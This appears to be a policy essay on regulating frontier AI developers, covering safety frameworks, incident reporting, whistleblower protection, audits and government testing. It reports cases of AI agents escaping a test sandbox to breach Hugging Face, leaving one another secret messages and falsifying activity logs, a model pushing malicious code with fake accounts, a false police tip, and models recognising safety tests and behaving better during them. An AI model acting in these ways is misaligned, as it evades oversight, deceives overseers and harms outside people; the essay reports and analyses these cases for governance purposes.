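SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, so the wording of the framework matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

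These scores need careful interpretation because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and a company may do things it has not promised in writing. The researchers also scored only whether a commitment was present, not its quality. Comparing the companies with one another is fairer. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more without inventing new practices.

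The frameworks' wording is a bigger problem than the scores. Many companies write that they "may consider" pausing development or will act "as appropriate", and do not make clear who makes the final decision. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without breaking a promise.

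Some vagueness is sensible when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. But SB 53's penalty creates a bad incentive to be vague, because a company that promises to stop a release if a model passes a particular test can break the law, which is hardly possible if it only promises to "consider appropriate measures". Officials could reduce this incentive by requiring a minimum level of detail. Singer and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

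### Changes that companies do not announce

A company can also escape a promise by rewriting it. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of the same twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how strongly it bound the company. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about each change.

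Suppose a company used to promise outside testing before every release and now promises it only "where feasible". In its changelog, the company mentions an update to the section on outside testing, but not that the promise is weaker. Zhu calls this a partial announcement. The lenient rate of silent revision is the share of material changes that companies did not mention at all, and the strict rate also includes those they partially announced. Zhu found a lenient rate of 30% and a strict rate of 64%, so companies described about a third of material changes too vaguely for a reader to know what had happened.

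Of the changes that Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Carelessness alone doesn't easily explain this difference, since it should leave improvements unannounced about as often. But the difference doesn't prove that companies meant to hide anything, because they may simply like announcing improvements.

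The study has several weaknesses. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. Repeated runs of the AI agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the company had announced it. Zhu also recorded a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which raises the 75% figure. The count gives dropping an important promise the same weight as dropping a trivial one. The strict and lenient rates are best read as a range, and the appropriate point within it depends on how much readers should have to work out for themselves.

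Publishing a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, solves much of the problem. Anthropic has done this with each revision of its main framework since version 2.2. Zhu found that the redline for one of these revisions showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries fully identified only three. xAI, by contrast, revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes.

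SB 53 requires companies to justify a material change to their framework but not to list what changed. Zhu recommends requiring the list, which seems an easy improvement because companies can produce a redline automatically. Readers also need the old versions. Anthropic has a separate framework for legal compliance, and its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company has withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers can no longer compare them with the changelog.

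### Whether frameworks bind

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. Such a penalty would not stop a company from releasing a valuable model, though the bad publicity might. No penalty under the law appears to have become public by early December 2026. Stelling and colleagues noted in 2025 that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework, and only a case is likely to settle that.

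California already plans to go beyond disclosure. On 18 November 2026, the Governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The best recent example of a company holding back a model over its own safety standards is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

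OpenAI gave up a planned release, so its standards clearly had some force, but it is less clear that publishing a framework gave them that force. Jain referred to company standards, which may include internal rules that appear in no public document. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and much of the harm from selling it would have fallen on OpenAI. The company had further reason for caution because its agent had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier. A stronger test would be a case where the published framework plainly required the company to delay a model that customers wanted and that endangered mainly other people.

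### What publication has changed

Outsiders have learned a good deal from disclosure. Stelling and colleagues needed the published frameworks to show how little the companies promise, and Zhu needed them to trace how those promises weakened. Some companies also publish facts that SB 53 does not require. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents.

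There is also evidence that outside pressure changes what companies publish. When the transparency index first asked companies for reports in 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, in almost the same words as SB 53. A company can make these changes to its documents without testing its models any more carefully.

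Nobody has yet measured whether disclosure laws make AI developers safer, and the methods used to study disclosure by water suppliers and mines will be hard to apply to AI. Those studies compared thousands of suppliers or mines that had to disclose information with similar ones that did not. SB 53 imposed its full duties on all the large developers at once, and there are only a handful of them. Comparing models trained with just over and just under 10^26 operations would not help much either, because developers can choose which side of the threshold a model falls on and may test models on both sides in the same way.

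Researchers could instead count how often a company delays, alters or abandons a model because of what its tests found. They would get little of this data from SB 53, which requires a public report only when a developer releases a model. OpenAI did not have to publish the test results that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. If developers had to publish a short account of each such decision, with the dangerous details removed, researchers could see how often frameworks lead a company to do something it would rather not do.

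## Incident reporting and whistleblower protection

Incident reports record failures that have happened, including those missing from a developer's safety framework because nobody thought to test for them. Reporting makes people safer only if somebody notices the event and reports it, the recipient compares it with similar events, and somebody then fixes the cause. Aviation has one of the longest records of doing this.

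### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

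In 1975 the FAA started a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the agency collecting their reports could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports and set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. Its analysts read them, call the sender if something is unclear, and then remove names and other identifying details. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They publish reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter, so a pilot can learn from a mistake at another airline. NASA has received more than two million reports.

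The FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA gives up some penalties for honest mistakes, but it learns about hazards it would probably never have discovered, since most near misses leave no wreckage to investigate.

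Nobody has established how many accidents the aviation reporting system prevented, because its effect is hard to separate from improvements in aircraft, training and radar over the same decades. The best evidence that it works is that it has uncovered hazards such as confusing charts and runway markings, and that pilots keep using it.

### Why a count of reports does not measure danger

Drug regulators also rely on reports, which leave out most side effects. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared reported side effects with more thorough counts. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The median was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

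Suppose a drug causes 10,000 side effects a year and doctors report 6% of them, so the regulator receives 600 reports. If a newspaper story then makes doctors more alert and they report 12%, the regulator receives 1,200 reports, even though the drug harms no more people than before.

Regulators partly get around this by comparing proportions. If 30 of 1,000 reports about a new drug (3%) mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of reports about all other drugs, the ratio is 6. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 is a reason to investigate if there are at least three cases and the result passes a statistical test. Under-reporting that affects all of a drug's side effects equally cancels out of the ratio, but publicity about one side effect still distorts it.

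This method needs thousands of reports, and only a handful of developers build frontier AI. For AI, as in aviation, the detail in each report is therefore likely to be the useful part. Ranking companies by their number of incidents would also reward those that look least carefully for them. OpenAI allegedly told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but a company with poor monitoring could honestly report far fewer incidents.

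A 2020 study by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than a million reports that employees made through their companies' internal hotlines. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines afterwards. This does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits or reduced fines, because better-run companies may also get more reports, but it suggests that a high number of reports can be a good sign.

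### What the AI laws count as an incident

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California now requires them too, and New York will when the RAISE Act takes effect.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
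| What counts | Mostly events that have killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic damage; also some deception by a model | Same definition as California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
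| What the public gets | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 | Yearly reports from the new office | No automatic publication |

New York has the shortest deadline of the three states for most events, but a short deadline is of little use for events that the definition excludes. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, divide the definition that California, New York and Illinois share into four categories. Three of them require actual harm: bodily injury or death after someone gains access to a model's weights, the same after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. These three exclude near misses, such as that of the crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974, and the state would probably hear about most of the events they do cover on the news. The California Assembly analysis shows that legislators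 limited some categories to actual harm late in the bill's passage.

The remaining category covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's definition covers much less extreme harm, including the death of one person, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised several of its terms as undefined or unclear. The EU Code also calls for more reporting after the first notice, including a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that in California a developer has to send little more than the date and a brief summary.

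Neither the EU nor California offers companies that report incidents the kind of protection from penalties that the FAA offers pilots. The European Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California protects trade secrets and security details by exempting reports from its public-records law, according to Kumayama, Levi and colleagues in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. But confidentiality does not stop an authority from penalising the company that reported.

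### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents in May 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In the following weeks, the agents broke out of an internal hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office.

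California did not require a report of the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had been hurt, so only the deception category could have applied.

KQED reads SB 53 as excluding the incident because it happened during a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the law's wording, which excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI was testing hacking ability and had not planned an attack on a real company. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. These findings make it much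 easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. A lawyer could still dispute whether a breach with limited damage showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

So a developer might need a long investigation to find out whether it had to report the event within 15 days of discovering it. Arnold and Llerena object that a law should not require a company to have this information before it reports, because reporting is supposed to produce it.

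State senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. The bill's definition of an incident included cases where a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. He may be right, but the condition about increased risk would have left room for much the same argument.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under EU law, but they warn that future incidents may not be.

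The public learned a good deal about this incident anyway. Hugging Face published a 23-page report, and OpenAI added details to its own account in late July, according to Fortune (2026). But Hugging Face was capable and had an obvious interest in publishing, while a small business might never have noticed the intrusion.

### Events that no rule brought to light

Two earlier incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public through outsiders. In May the agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board, but Reuters did not link the takeover to OpenAI until September. Independent researchers then reported that agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's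 *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company had not formally notified the EU of either event, and infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The Act does not settle how severe an incident must be, so that reading is possible.

After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during the summer. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a Bot Mutiny article relaying a Euronews report, gives the number of organisations as three. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover this case either. In the EU, the five-day deadline would apply if the intrusions amounted to serious cybersecurity breaches. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

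The least dramatic case may be the most useful for judging the rules. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October report, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. On 9 October Anthropic published an account of unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

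No AI reporting law appears to have required Anthropic to tell anyone about the tip. It injured nobody, the model deceived the police rather than its developer, and a model this small may be below California's compute threshold. But it was the kind of near miss that aviation reporting systems collect, because a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The delay also shows a weakness of deadlines that run from discovery, since a company that takes two months to notice an event can still report it on time.

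OpenAI's most consequential response was to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, describes the pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If the model's internet access hurt nobody, it would count as an incident in California only under the deception category, and a decision to pause is not an incident under either California's or the EU's definition. OpenAI changed its practices within two weeks, but the law did not ensure that other developers would learn from the problem.

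Developers share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, including through its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A company outside such a group would have to rely on what is published. News-based databases are a poor substitute for detailed reports. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 incident entries, each represented by one media article. The articles show which responses the press reported, but not whether anyone carried them out or whether they worked.

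### How to make reporting more useful

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research institute GovAI, proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to events during training, testing and internal use. Developers would also have to keep specified records, make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its operator, and show that they had fixed the cause of an incident. The last requirement would address a weakness in the reporting deadlines, which a company can meet without fixing anything.

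Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on whether officials would learn something new about a risk from an event, such as an unexpected hacking ability or a failed safeguard. To limit the burden, they suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency. Less urgent events could wait for a periodic report. This seems better than asking engineers to decide in the middle of an incident whether a model has "deceived" them.

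The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress a week after Hugging Face announced the breach, would require reports only for events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Read literally, that would exclude the incident its sponsors cited as a reason for the bill. Excluding tests makes sense when a tester asks a model to misbehave and it does so safely inside the test, but not once the model has reached somebody else's computers.

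In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Wider reporting duties will work better if honest reports do not routinely lead to penalties. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Aviation's version suggests sensible limits: the protection should cover only unintentional events that are reported quickly, and should exclude serious accidents. But giving immunity to a company is riskier than giving it to a pilot, because a careless pilot usually endangers himself too, while an AI developer can profit from a shortcut that endangers outsiders. A safe harbor could reduce the state's penalties and still let a victim such as Hugging Face sue.

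It may also help to send different events to different bodies. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) draw on other industries to argue for combining different kinds of reporting. A regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious incidents, while an organisation without enforcement powers, like NASA in aviation, could collect reports of near misses from individual engineers. A company's lawyers would have less control over the near-miss reports.

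### What insiders reveal

All these duties depend on the company admitting that something went wrong. If it does not, employees can tell an authority. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the US securities regulator 7%.

Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. One likely reason is that employees who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, and the government pays for much of American health care. But of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

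Fraud is easier to recognise than an unsafe AI model, and it usually breaks a clear law. But insiders have also exposed safety problems. In 1994 a former paralegal, Merrell Williams, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The documents showed that the company had privately accepted for decades that nicotine was addictive.

AI oversight now lacks this kind of evidence about what a company knew. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. An employee might be able to say what managers knew in May.

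### Who gets protection

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give the whistleblower monthly updates. An employee who suffers retaliation can seek a court order and legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove it would have acted the same way without the report.

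Late amendments removed contractors from SB 53, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises how far the amendments narrowed eligibility. If an engineer who maintains servers had noticed the agents' message board in May, SB 53 would probably not have protected the engineer, who has no risk-management role. A member of the safety team would have qualified, but would have needed reasonable cause to connect the message board to a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. California's general whistleblower law covers ordinary employees who report suspected crimes or other violations, but a dangerous AI experiment may not break any law.

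New York legislators took whistleblower protection out of RAISE before it passed, and CSIS notes that most comparable frameworks include it. The omission matters less than it appears to because New York's labour law already protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger need not be catastrophic, so in some respects a contractor in New York has better protection than one in California.

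The EU extends its general whistleblower directive to violations of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for reports, and whistleblowers can also go to the press if authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive mainly protects people who report violations of law, so the vague definition of a serious incident creates uncertainty for them too. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but the directive offers little practical help if an American employer then fires them.

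## Independent audits and government testing

Whistleblowers can expose only what they happen to see, and many risk their jobs by doing so. An independent audit makes it the job of someone outside the company to look. People use "audit" to mean two things in AI. A model test measures what one model can do or how it tends to behave, for example by asking it to break into a practice network. An audit of a company's practices examines how its staff manage risk, including who can copy the model, who monitors the alarms and who can stop a release.

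Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was already measuring how well its agents could hack. Auditors reviewing its practices might have checked whether the test network was really cut off from the internet, and what staff did about the irregular activity they detected in May. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits should cover the whole company, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

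### How an audit works

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, distinguish audits that a company does of itself, audits done for a customer, and "third-party" audits by a supposedly independent body. The "third-party" label can mislead, because the company being audited often chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor known for harsh reports may then struggle to find clients.

Auditors also need access to confidential information. They had some way to see it in every established audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed, from nursing homes to financial accounts, but outsiders who study AI mostly have no such access. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to a model's internals, the training process, staff and records of decisions. Most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When a developer shares more, it usually negotiates a private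 contract, and it can influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

The auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against. A law can supply one, as it does for organic food. If the standard is the company's own safety framework, a promise that the company "may consider" a pause gives the auditor almost nothing to check.

Finally, someone has to read the audit's findings and be able to act on them. Even a correct finding can mislead if the company chooses what the audit examines. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised that it was 100% accurate under a civil liberties group's test method while it faced legal action over how it had collected people's photographs. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. The public summary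 will be more trustworthy if the auditor writes it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution. Auditors had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

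For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new rules, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these "back-checks". The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

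Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. The table compares the two groups of plants. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants under the new rules |
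|---|---|---|
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new rules therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more pollution when they worked under the new rules, so the result isn't explained by better auditors volunteering for the new scheme.

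About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the difference was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

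Better audits reduced pollution almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These plants had the most reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator was far more likely to punish extreme violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when a plant was less than 50% over.

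Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes support one another, since an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients without random assignment. They tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. But about 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, and over a longer period the engineering colleges might have begun to collude with auditors.

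AI developers could also pay into a central fund, and a second team could repeat a sample of the auditor's tests. Random assignment would be harder because there are only a handful of developers and few qualified auditors, who would need time to learn each company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about the client is expensive. The biggest difference is that AI auditors mostly lack a numerical limit to check against, which Gujarat's auditors had.

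### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves most of the choices to the company being audited. Since July 2023, employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and still comply, although other laws against discrimination apply.

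The employer hires the auditor and, in practice, decides whether it needs one. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or weighs heavily in the decision, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, since each might have used no such tool or decided that its tool was exempt. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, because publishing the ratio could help somebody sue for discrimination.

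The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Gujarat's regulator at least knew roughly which plants had to submit a report and could close those that didn't. New York City had no list of the employers covered, so it could infer very little from a missing audit. An AI audit law would avoid this problem if it required developers to register with the regulator, including those that think they are exempt.

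### Audits and outside testing in AI rules

California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53. Illinois has since passed SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Yearly audits are better suited to things that change slowly, such as security and who makes decisions, than to individual models, which a developer may release and replace between audits. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, and want extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

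The EU's Code of Practice concentrates on model tests. A company that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators test its most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, found no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

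The exception for a failed search is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Act gives the AI Office some protection against this by letting it test a model itself or appoint independent experts when the company's information is insufficient.

Independent audits can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. By level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The paper recommends level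 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers.

Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a rule requiring more outside assessment. That is a reason to check the auditors too. The paper proposes a body to do this, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

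### Testing by government institutes

Governments can also test models themselves. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It also had a memorandum of understanding with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Late that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

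These tests can improve a product. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's testers took to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

A government institute doesn't take fees from the developer, so it avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted audits in Gujarat. But under a voluntary agreement it relies on the developer for access, and a company that dislikes one report could give it less access to the next model. The agreements also give the institutes no power to stop a release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and soaring computing costs are leaving the researchers who evaluate frontier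 models short of time and money.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests.

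### When the model recognises the test

Some AI models can now often tell when they are being tested, so they could behave differently during a test, just as a factory that knows when the inspector is coming can turn on its filters for the day. AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same figure. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within months.

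Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well during it. Suppose a safe model passes 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. A pass is then 4.5 times as likely from the safe model. If the dangerous model recognises the test half the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 60% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.5. If it recognises the test 96% of the time, it passes about 97% of the time, more often than the safe model. A pass is then no evidence of safety, and a regulator could not rely on it to approve models.

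That is the worst case. A model that considers whether it is in a test may not be sure, and may behave the same way regardless. The evidence on how much behaviour changes is mixed:

- Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it.
- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result, the work of a couple of days, very tentative.
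- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially.

The OpenAI result means that a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. An auditor who knows only that a model noticed the test therefore can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

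Failed tests deserve more weight than passed ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can still hurt them.

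Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. Passing more tests of the same kind would not settle the disagreement.

### Evidence beyond behaviour in tests

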